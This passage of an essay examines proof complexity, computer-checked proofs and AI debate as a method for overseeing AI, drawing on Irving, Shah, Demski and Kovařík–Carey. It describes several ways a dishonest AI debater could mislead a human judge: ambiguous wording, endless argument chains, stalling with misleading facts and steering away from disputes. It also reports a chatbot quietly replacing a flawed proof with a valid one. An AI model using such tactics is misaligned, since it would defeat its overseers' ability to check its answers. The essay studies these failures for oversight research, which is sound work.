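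Some claims that something does not exist have short certificates. A prime number has no factors apart from 1 and itself, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 how to certify that. For 13, the certificate is the number 2. When divided by 13, 2^12 leaves remainder 1, but 2^6 and 2^4 do not. The exponents 6 and 4 come from dividing 12 by its prime factors, 2 and 3. These facts imply that the powers of 2 leave every remainder from 1 to 12, which would be impossible if 13 had a factor other than 1 and itself. For a large number, the prime factors used in the certificate need certificates too, and so do theirs, which makes the full proof a small tree of certificates. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena later found a fast algorithm that needs no certificate.

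Nobody has found anything similar for formulas without solutions. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved in 1979 that NP = coNP if and only if some proof system with a fast checker has a short proof for every formula that has no solution. If NP = coNP, every question in coNP would have short certificates for both answers. Finding them might still be hopeless, and "short" might mean the hundredth power of the input length. Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP are different. If so, any proof system that a judge with limited time adopts will lack short proofs for infinitely many formulas without solutions. Some correct answers would then have no usable written argument, even though a long enough calculation could establish each of them. The judge might still do better by questioning whoever defends the answer.

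A recent claim bears on how long these certificates need to be. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, is that solving formulas with three entries per bracket takes exponential time in the worst case. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that an internal model had found a faster algorithm, which counts a formula's solutions exactly. The group examining it includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, but its members stressed that taking part does not certify the result. If the algorithm works, a record of a run that counts zero solutions would prove that there are none, and for large formulas it would be shorter than a list of all the combinations. But it could still be much longer than any fixed power of the formula's length, so the claim does not settle whether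 NP = coNP.

### Pigeons and holes

Researchers have proved minimum lengths for proofs in particular proof systems. Resolution, for example, has a single rule, which lets us infer "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A resolution proof that a formula has no solution starts from the formula's clauses (the parts in brackets) and ends with a contradiction.

Suppose somebody claims that three pigeons can each have a place in two holes, A and B, with at most one pigeon per hole. Write 1A for "pigeon 1 is in hole A", and so on. The formula has nine clauses. Three of them give each pigeon a hole, such as (1A or 1B). The other six stop pigeons from sharing, such as (not 1A or not 2A). Resolution refutes the claim as follows:

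1. (1A or 1B) and (not 1A or not 2A) give (1B or not 2A).
2. Adding (2A or 2B) gives (1B or 2B). One of the first two pigeons is in hole B.
3. Adding (not 1B or not 3B) gives (2B or not 3B).
4. Adding (not 2B or not 3B) gives (not 3B). The third pigeon is not in hole B.
5. The same four moves with the holes exchanged give (not 3A).
6. Pigeon 3 needs a hole, and (3A or 3B) now gives a contradiction in two more moves.

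In *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985), Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution refutation of the pigeonhole formula for n + 1 pigeons and n holes grows exponentially with n. For some constant c greater than 1 and all large enough n, every refutation contains at least c^n clauses, while the formula itself has only about n³/2.

A child can see that the pigeons don't fit, because n + 1 is more than n. Resolution cannot count. Each line of a resolution proof can only list alternatives about where individual pigeons are, so the proof has to work through a huge number of arrangements. Cook found in 1976 that short proofs become possible if the rules also allow new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones, and Samuel Buss found short proofs in ordinary textbook logic in 1987. As with Gödel's speed-up, the proof becomes short in a richer system. Haken's theorem therefore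 does not show that NP and coNP differ. That would require formulas that are hard for every proof system, and nobody has a comparable lower bound even for ordinary textbook logic.

### Very large proofs in practice

Most of the largest computer-produced proofs show that something does not exist. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved in 2016 that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

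A list of 7,824 colours proves the first half of this answer, and a simple program can check it almost instantly. Proving the second half means ruling out more than 10^2,300 possible colourings. Heule and colleagues used symmetry and logical inference to avoid most of this work, then split the rest into about a million cases and checked them in two days on 800 processor cores. The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. They also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which other people can rebuild it. Heule's later proof about a five-colour problem takes up two petabytes, about ten times as much.

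These proofs formally satisfy the weak hypothesis, since they consist of tiny steps that a person could check one at a time. Nobody could read all the steps, and the proofs do not explain why colouring becomes impossible at 7,825 in particular. There may be a short proof that nobody has found. Haken's theorem rules out short resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle, but no known theorem rules out short proofs about these triples in stronger systems.

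Chess endgames are similar. An endgame table records which side wins from each position and how soon. A program builds it by starting with every checkmate position and working backwards. By 2012 researchers at Moscow State University had built tables for positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, which took up about 140 terabytes. The longest forced win in them takes 549 moves. Each entry is the root of an argument tree. To show that White wins in 549 moves, the tree gives one move for White and, for each possible reply by Black, an argument that White then wins in 548 or fewer. The leaves of the tree are checkmates, which a beginner can recognise.

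Even so, strong players cannot explain the moves. Lewis Stiller found a 243-move win by computer in 1991, and the Dutch writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster would play such an endgame no better than somebody who had learned chess the day before. Nobody knows whether a short explanation exists. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is as hard as any problem that can be solved in exponential time. If every win on such boards had a short proof that could be checked quickly, NP would contain all those problems, which very few theorists believe. The result does not apply to a board of fixed size, however, so a short explanation of the 549 moves remains possible.

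### What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

Human referees can fail to verify proofs far smaller than these. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a grocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, the last part of it done with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem".

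Hales then set out to write a proof that a computer could check from the axioms up. He and 21 colleagues finished it in 2014 and published it in 2017 as *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. They used proof assistants, programs that help people write formal proofs and check each step. A reader no longer has to follow the argument, but still has to trust two things.

Anyone who relies on a computer-checked proof has to trust the checker. Most proof assistants confine the checking to a small core program, or kernel, so that a mistake elsewhere cannot let a bad proof through. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light has only a few hundred lines of code. Coq, another proof assistant, has a larger kernel, and in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues noted that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. Checking the same proof with a second, independently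 written kernel reduces the risk of accepting a bad proof.

A person also has to check the formal statement, because the kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a line of code but not that the line means what the mathematicians intended. The formal statement of Kepler's conjecture is that for any set of points at least 2 apart, there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the points lie within distance r of the origin. A mathematician can see that this amounts to the familiar claim about balls of radius 1. But small differences in definitions matter. In Lean, the proof assistant that AI companies mostly use, 3 − 5 is 0 if both are natural numbers, and 1/0 is 0. Someone who overlooks this can write a formal statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one.

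A judge can replace a tree of any size with two leaves, "the kernel is sound" and "this formal statement means what it should". The formal statement is usually short enough to read, though it may take an expert to understand it.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, in which a smoothly flowing fluid breaks down in finite time, together with a proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof does not follow the paper. At one point the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and so proves less. Elsewhere both the estimate and the method used to reach it differ.

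Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a true claim about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a wrong proof, which factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version of the proof. The chatbot found the right factors and returned a correct Lean proof, so the wrong proof seemed to have passed. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, a system may replace a faulty argument with a valid one.

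This matters little for whether the theorem is true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. But hardly anybody has read the verified Lean proof, and nobody has yet fully verified the readable one in the paper. The paper also contains many intermediate results that other mathematicians might want to use, and the Lean check does not guarantee those. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a guide to the use of AI in information theory, makes the same point more generally: formal verification neither explains the ideas behind a result nor supports claims that appear only in the prose.

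### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model about 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem about approximation algorithms, and of a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis.

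OpenAI provided a Lean proof for each of the ten results it released in August (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). In October, only about 42% of the main results had one. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems, so even the results with Lean proofs still needed that check.

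Humans have to check the rest, and errors turned up at once. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two relied on the same construction. Other manuscripts also build on each other, so more failures of this kind are possible. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of 38 groups of these results, lists several that depend on manuscripts nobody has verified. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs.

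Verification does not seem to have moved quickly since. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expected errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones, and worried mainly about the majority without a Lean proof. Infobae also reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. If specialists cannot follow a proof and a judge has no formal version, the proof is not much use to the judge even if it is correct.

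AI systems can do some of the refereeing. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a program in which one model looks for possible errors and another checks each of them. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints about major problems, OSVerify found a mathematical mistake that OpenAI's own models had missed and that human experts then confirmed. The main conclusions survived after revision. OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after the draft had passed twelve rounds of review by other AI systems. A clean report from an AI reviewer is therefore weaker evidence than a formal proof, and this may be true of OSVerify's reports too.

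Outsiders cannot check some of the claims. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI was keeping it private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

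## How a debate checks a large tree by following one path

A debate about the claim that Heule and colleagues proved in 200 terabytes could be very short. Alice says that no red-and-blue colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 avoids Pythagorean triples of one colour. Bob says that one does, so he has to write it down for the judge to check. If Bob can find such a colouring whenever one exists, his failure to produce one shows that Alice is right, and the judge doesn't have to check the 200-terabyte proof.

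Most arguments need a longer exchange, but the judge still checks only the part of Alice's argument that Bob chooses to attack.

### Shah's honest strategy

Shah gave a general form of the argument in his exchange with Demski. Suppose that the weak hypothesis holds, so that the correct answer has a finite tree, and that Alice knows the tree. She can then play as follows:

1. Alice states the answer together with the subanswers directly below it in the tree, and claims that the answer follows from them.
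2. Bob disputes one of the subanswers, or concedes.
3. If Bob disputes a subanswer, Alice supports it in the same way, with the subanswers directly below it.
4. When Bob disputes a leaf, the judge checks it.

Each dispute moves the debate one level down. The tree is finite, so the debate reaches a leaf unless Bob concedes first. Clause 2 of the hypothesis guarantees that a human can verify the leaf, so Alice wins whatever Bob does. If the rules also let Bob deny that an answer follows from its subanswers, Alice still wins, because clause 3 guarantees that the judge can verify that step.

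Alice can always win by being honest, so she has nothing to gain by lying. If the two players state their answers at the same time, honesty guarantees each at least an even chance of winning, which is the most any player can guarantee in a symmetric game.

This proves completeness for debates of unlimited length. The proof that a liar loses requires clause 4, under which the judge never accepts a wrong answer on the basis of correct subanswers. If Alice's answer is wrong, she needs at least one false subanswer to support it. When Bob disputes that subanswer, she needs another false claim to support it, and so on down to a false leaf, which the judge rejects. This works only if Bob knows at every level which subanswer is false and Alice's argument eventually reaches a leaf.

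### A tree with a million leaves

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 82,025 of the 2^20 whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575 are prime. She says the lower half of the range contains 43,390 primes and the upper half 38,635, and the judge checks that these add up to 82,025. Bob says which half she has miscounted, Alice splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 splits the range contains a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

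The full tree splits in two at each of 20 levels, so it has 1,048,576 leaves. A judge who spent a minute on each leaf would need about two years without a break. The debate requires 20 additions and one test of whether a number is prime.

Alice's figures are correct, so Bob can't win. If she had said 82,026, she would have had to add the extra prime to one half of the range at each split. If she always added it to the upper half, she would end up claiming that 1,048,575 is prime, which the judge can see is false because it ends in 5. She would do better to end at 1,018,081, which is 1,009 × 1,009 and has no smaller prime factor. But Bob could then show the judge that it isn't prime by suggesting 1,009 as a divisor.

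An auditor who picked a leaf at random would have less than one chance in a million of finding the single false one. Bob finds it every time if he knows the true counts, so the strength of the evidence depends on who chose the path. Irving and colleagues make the same point about the game of Go. The best first move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is some evidence about which move that is. A game between beginners would be much weaker evidence.

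The debate grows slowly as the problem gets bigger. A debate about how many primes have up to 300 binary digits takes 300 splits, whereas the fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^150 steps.

Halving also shortens arguments that are long chains of steps. Suppose a calculation has a million steps, each using the result of the one before. Alice states the result after 500,000 steps and the result at the end, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the half Bob picks, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step. This works only if each step has one definite outcome and the judge can read the intermediate results.

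### What perfect debaters can settle

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with no limit on time, using memory below some fixed power of the question's length. Questions about the number of primes in a range belong to it, because a computer can test the numbers one at a time and store only the running total. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, since a computer can try every certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. Most theorists expect it to be much larger than either.

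Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They showed that for every problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge for which debate gives the right answer, if both debaters play perfectly and the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length. The proof relies on a standard result that every question q in PSPACE can take the form

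∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

In words, there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃, and so on, for which the fast algorithm H outputs yes. This describes a game in which Alice chooses x₁, x₃ and the other odd-numbered statements, Bob chooses the rest, and H is the judge. If the answer to the question is yes, Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob can say; otherwise, Bob has a winning reply to everything Alice can say.

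The number of statements in a debate determines which questions it can settle. With none, the judge works alone and can answer only questions in P. A single statement from Alice is a certificate, which extends this to NP. Adding a reply from Bob gives a larger class, Σ₂P, and each further statement moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. A debate with a fixed number of statements stays at a fixed level, so as far as anyone knows, covering all of PSPACE requires more statements as questions get longer.

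For example, Alice and Bob can debate whether White wins the 549-move chess endgame by playing it out, with Alice as White. The judge sees who gets checkmated.

### The assumption of unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues presented these results as analogies and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Their theorem shows that a weak judge does not necessarily limit what the debaters can establish, but it does not show whether real debaters can play well enough.

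In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared several oversight methods by the hardest problems each can solve when the AI systems play perfectly. He pointed out that the judge trusts the answer on the assumption that the systems are playing perfectly, rather than verifying it in the usual sense. If we count only what the judge could confirm from the transcript without that assumption, debate reaches only NP, because a transcript that is convincing no matter who wrote it is an NP certificate.

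One reader objected that people probably can't build machines that solve problems outside P, so no real system will play perfectly, and safety arguments that assume perfect play won't apply to real systems. Another replied that results about ideal conditions still give some reason for trust. For example, people trust a learning algorithm more if it provably reaches the best strategy with infinite data. The second reader also thought it a mistake to treat a human judge as able to solve every problem in P, because complexity classes describe how quickly problems get harder as they grow, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can find a solution to a formula with ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete (among the hardest in NP). But no person can multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P.

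The colouring example shows how much the assumption matters. If Bob has far less computing power than Heule and colleagues had, or a worse method, he will probably fail to produce a colouring whether or not one exists, so the judge learns very little from his failure.

### Questioning copies of a debater

Halving a long calculation fails when the intermediate results are too long for the judge to read. Alice can then only describe them, and a dishonest debater can exploit an ambiguous description. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's research on debate in late 2019, gives an example with primes. A dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. Asked to split the claim, the debater says that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the opponent attacks the second figure, the debater can say that "between" includes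 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent instead objects that adding the figures counts 5 twice, the debater can say that "between" excludes 5.

Asking what "between" means does not always let the opponent find the error. Barnes and colleagues considered a calculation with 2^n steps whose intermediate states are longer than the whole debate. After two moves, the descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. The beginning and the end may each fit a huge number of possible middle states, although no middle state fits both. The honest debater cannot find out which half is wrong with a reasonable number of questions.

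Their solution is cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate and show the judge the answer. The copy doesn't know what has been said since then, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. If a dishonest debater has a definite calculation in mind from the start, the opponent can locate the wrong step. If it doesn't, its copies will give answers that conflict with what it says later, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

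NEXP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. With cross-examination, perfect debaters can settle every question in NEXP, which includes all of PSPACE and probably much more.

For example, suppose a short program describes a map with 2^100 countries by working out, for any two of them, whether they share a border. Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour the map so that no two neighbours match. Such a colouring is too large to write down. Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one country and another copy for the colour of a neighbouring country. He needs two copies because a single Alice, asked about both countries in turn, could always name two different colours. The copies are identical and cannot communicate, so their answers to all possible questions amount to one fixed colouring.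 If three colours are not enough, that colouring must give some pair of neighbours the same colour, and a Bob with unlimited computing power can work out which pair to ask about.

People can't be copied, so cross-examining them needs a substitute for copying. Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two. A player's partner leaves the room and later answers the same question as the player, after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The opposing team wins if it can tell the partner's answer from the player's. Barnes and colleagues thought that a sufficiently evasive debater might still get around cross-examination.

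### Reading 23 bits out of a million

The theorems above concern which questions debate can settle, but not how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict. The transcript itself can be any length.

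A circuit is a calculation made of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. For instance, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that if a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

Take a circuit with a million gates, and suppose Alice claims that its final output is 0.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, which takes a million bits.
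2. Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. A million is slightly less than 2^20, so he needs 20 bits to name it.
3. The judge reads those 20 bits, then the three bits that Alice wrote for that gate's output and its two inputs.
4. If it is an AND gate and Alice wrote inputs of 1 and 0 but an output of 1, Bob wins.

The judge has read 23 bits. If the true output is 1, Bob can always name a mistake. Either Alice wrote 1 for the final gate, which contradicts her claim that the output is 0, or she wrote 0, in which case at least one gate must be wrong, because correct gates lead to a correct output. If the true output is 0 and Alice has been honest, there is no mistake to find.

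Following a path through the same circuit can take much longer. Suppose the million gates form a thousand layers of a thousand. If the debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow, another of the theorems shows that the judge reads at most 1,001 bits. If Alice writes everything down first, that limit falls to 23. A deep argument therefore need not be a problem for the judge if Alice can write out all of it and Bob can search what she has written.

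The main theorem applies the same trick to the judge's own work. In any debate with a fast judge, Alice can also write out every step of the judge's calculation, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The judge then checks one step instead of the whole calculation. So for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. The converse also holds. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a modest amount of fixed advice for each question length.

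The judge could not manage with much less reading. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n of them, because k yes-or-no readings can lead to only about 2^k different places in the question. For a million-bit question, the minimum is 20 bits. A judge who chooses at random what to read, and who may be wrong a third of the time, can reduce this minimum by at most about three bits.

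The conclusion by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a million-bit question takes "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem, is too optimistic as a general statement. Twenty is the minimum for a question of that length, and the number their method needs grows with the size of the judge's calculation. If that calculation has as many gates as the cube of the question's length, the method takes 63 bits, which is still very few for such a long question.

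The judge also has to know how the circuit fits together and what each gate should do, which the number of bits does not measure. For a human judge this may be most of the effort, because a single subclaim from the middle of an unfamiliar argument can take hours to understand. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list among their open problems whether the judge's reading stays this short with weaker debaters, and whether debates between real language models behave the same way.

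### Trees deeper than the debate

In Shah's proof, the players get as many rounds as they need. If the debate about primes had to stop after ten rounds, Alice and Bob would still be arguing about a range of 1,024 numbers. Near a million, roughly one number in 14 is prime, so a claim of 74 primes and a claim of 75 would look equally plausible to the judge. When a debate has to stop early, a dishonest Alice can always keep her mistake in a part of the tree that the debate doesn't reach.

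This difficulty is why Shah concedes that the depth-limited hypothesis is presumably false. Halving helps with chains of steps, and writing everything down helps with circuits, but both require more of the debaters. Neither helps if the correct answer has no argument that fits within the limits.

Barnes and colleagues tried rules with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, both sides supported their positions with two to four short claims and objected to each other's claims. The next round was about one of the disputed objections, and when the rounds ran out, the judge decided the last dispute as it stood. If the players stopped disputing each other's objections before then, the judge could take that as evidence that the objections were good, but had no such evidence if the rounds simply ran out.

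Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which short debates can miss the truth completely. The world is a list of features, and the correct answer is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, and then the two take turns truthfully revealing N features each. The judge updates perfectly on this evidence, and each debater does better the closer their answer is to the judge's final belief.

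In a debate with N rounds, the judge reaches the correct answer if it depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose there are 20 rounds, and the answer is 1 only if 21 features all equal 1. The judge considers each one extremely unlikely to be 1. Alice reveals 20 of them, all equal to 1, and Bob only has to avoid revealing any of the 21. The judge still expects the last one not to be 1, and so believes the answer is 0.

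In another example, the answer is 1 if an odd number of 21 coins have landed heads and 0 otherwise. As long as one coin is hidden, the judge thinks odd and even are equally likely. With 20 rounds, the best strategy for both debaters is to answer "one half", which is always wrong. If the judge instead expects nearly all the coins to show tails, each newly revealed head switches the judge from being nearly certain of one answer to being nearly certain of the other, so the judge's confidence doesn't show when the debate can stop.

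Both failures occur because the debaters in this model can reveal features but can't make claims about several at once. If Alice could say that the first eleven coins show an odd number of heads and the other ten an even number, Bob would have to dispute the claim about one of the groups, and at most five splits would narrow the dispute to a single coin. Similarly, if she could claim that all 21 features equal 1, Bob would have to name one that doesn't. Kovařík and Carey thought that such claims might be critical to debate's success.

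Their third problem, stalling, seems harder to remove. Bob reveals an unlikely fact that seems to ruin Alice's case, and she needs one or more other facts to explain it. If he has enough such facts, the debate ends before she has explained them all. True but misleading objections could have a similar effect in a debate held in ordinary language.

Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting some of these failures by swapping the order in which the debaters speak. Speaking last is an advantage because the opponent can't reply. If the swap changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

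Short debates are more accurate when a few features matter most. In one version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. The error is then at most L/32 after 25 rounds and L/1,024 after 100 rounds, where L limits how much the answer can vary.

### Endless trees and rival trees

Demski described a dishonest argument that never reaches a leaf. Asked for 2 + 2, Bob says 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If Alice disputes 2 + 3 = 6, he defends it by saying that 2 + 4 is 7. After 20 rounds he is defending 2 + 22 = 25. Each claim would follow if the next were true, so the judge never accepts a bad step and clause 4 holds throughout. Bob avoids losing because the debate never reaches a claim the judge can check directly. A judge who can add would notice the error immediately, but might miss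 a similar one in an unfamiliar subject.

Alice can respond by asking Bob how many levels his argument has. This may force him to contradict himself if the debate has unlimited length, but in a limited debate he can name a number so large that the debate ends before that happens. The judge could refuse any argument with more levels than there are rounds left, which would stop Bob but would also exclude every correct answer whose only arguments are that deep.

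Bob can also use an endless tree to avoid answering Alice. Shah's proof requires him to dispute one of her subanswers. Without that requirement, he can say that her argument must be wrong somewhere because his own shows that the answer is 5, and invite her to find the mistake in his. If she accepts, they spend the debate on Bob's tree and never return to hers.

Barnes and colleagues saw human debaters do much the same in their early debates, which had few rules. The dishonest side ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from its weak points. The researchers' later rules make each new round focus on one dispute. But Demski noticed that these rules let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue, so Bob could still choose one about his own argument. Shah suggested following both sides' arguments in parallel, which would double the work, and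 Demski agreed that this would fix that problem.

They still disagreed about what it means when a debater disputes nothing in the opponent's argument. Shah thought this was close to admitting that the argument is right. Demski thought the debater might have good reason to believe the argument is wrong without knowing where, because the mistake in a large argument can be deep in the tree. An honest debater in that position can't choose a branch for the judge to check.

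## Whether every wrong argument has a flaw that can be pointed out

People might be able to oversee AI systems safely without an argument for every correct answer, if every bad argument has a flaw that somebody can point out. A judge still couldn't learn answers that have no checkable argument, such as what Plato had for lunch, but nobody could talk the judge into a wrong answer. Demski hoped that an assumption like this could replace the weak factored cognition hypothesis as a basis for debate. The assumption fails if nobody can find the flaw, if nobody can describe it, or if the judge doesn't recognise it from the description.

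### From hellworlds to defeaters

The assumption started as a claim about possible futures. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) used "hellworld" for a world that is terrible by human standards, though it might look good, even irresistible, to anyone who didn't examine it closely. He asked whether a world could be terrible in a way that nobody could explain to us. This seems possible at first, because people can understand only a limited number of descriptions, and even fewer without the explanation changing their values. An AI that set out to build a hellworld could make the bad parts too complicated to describe.

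Armstrong thought that a trustworthy AI could nevertheless always summarise what was wrong with such a world. A world can violate human values only if there is some way to work out what those values are, perhaps by reconciling the ones people hold now or by asking what they would want after further thought. The AI could at least say which value the world violates and how the procedure produced that value. If it couldn't, it would be hard to see why the violated values should count as human. *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* calls such a case "almost definitionally impossible". Counterexamples are hard to find because, as one reader noticed, anyone who gives one has described it. The same reader suggested bad art as an example, since people can recognise it without being able to say formally what is wrong with it.

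Nearly two years later, Demski extended the idea from worlds to arguments in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. If every bad proposal has a defeater, an AI that reliably finds defeaters could help people choose safely among proposals. But training an AI to argue against proposals would not be enough, because it would also learn clever objections to good ones. Demski therefore assumed that bad objections have defeaters too, as do bad replies to objections, and so on. His reason, similar to Armstrong's, was that it is unclear what it would mean for an argument to be bad if nobody could ever say why.

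### A game of objections

In Demski's version of debate, one AI makes a proposal and the two then take turns to object. In one example, the AIs are asked what to do with a $100 bill, and the first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the owner may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that the owner's friend Sally would take the kitten, and the second concedes. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one, assuming that nothing will defeat the new statement in turn. An AI gains 1 point for a successful objection and its opponent loses 2, but an AI that concedes loses no points for conceding.

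The penalty is larger than the reward so that debaters don't gain from dishonest objections. If both were 1 point, a losing debater could gain a point with a bad objection and at worst lose it again to the reply. Sometimes the debate would stop before the reply, and the debater would keep the point.

Demski meant this game mainly to prevent mistakes and didn't expect it to produce every answer an AI could give. He imagined a judge approving routes for a travelling salesman, who could easily check the distances but unthinkingly accepts any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful". The other AI only has to explain the error. Such objections don't help the judge check anything bigger than a route, so Demski could argue only that his game reaches NP, the questions whose answers have short certificates.

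The game also protects the judge only on the question under debate. A reader of the essay pointed out that a debater can accurately say how much a policy would improve a statistic without mentioning a disaster the policy would cause elsewhere.

### Flaws that the judge cannot see

If an argument structured as a tree is flawed, some leaf is false or some step is invalid, and a debater who knows which one can point to it. A flaw that nobody can describe is more likely in a judgement without explicit steps, such as an investor's overall impression of a company.

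Describing a flaw doesn't guarantee that the judge will recognise it. One commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* separated two requirements. A debater must be able to describe the flaw simply enough for the judge to understand, and the judge must see that the description fits the argument. Armstrong's reasoning supports the first requirement but not the second. In the example of the forged letter that says Plato ate bread, a debater can describe the flaw in four words, "the letter is forged", but the judge has no evidence that this is true.

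Another commenter imagined someone who knows quantum mechanics only from popular science, and who spends a week with two superintelligent AIs before taking a mathematical test. One AI tries to help the person do well, the other tries to make them do badly, and the person doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected a poor result, because subtly wrong explanations would undermine the correct ones. The helpful AI could describe every error, but to the person its corrections would look much like the other AI's sabotage.

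### When correct arguments have convincing objections too

Shah pointed out that Demski also needed to assume that at least some good arguments have no objection that would convince the judge. In Demski's game, honest arguments differ from dishonest ones only in that nobody can defeat them. If every statement has a convincing objection, honest and dishonest play look the same to the players, and no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only stable strategy. Shah expected that either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or both would go on objecting until one of them got the last word.

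Demski suspected that every claim has a convincing objection, but he hoped that false objections would be harder to find than true ones. How much harder they have to be depends on the scoring rule. Suppose Bob lies and Alice knows the true objection. She gains 1 point for making it, but then loses 2 if Bob finds a false reply that convinces the judge. If the chance of that is p, she gains 1 − 2p points on average, so she should object only if p is below one half. If p is higher, she does better to concede, and Bob's lie stands. Demski agreed that keeping p below one half in every case is "a pretty high bar".

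His remaining hope was that a system that had become honest might stay honest during training, because lying well is a whole skill and training would have to reward each small step toward it. He admitted that it would be difficult to gain confidence in such assumptions, and said that spelling them out had somewhat reduced his own trust in debate.

### Flaws that nobody can find

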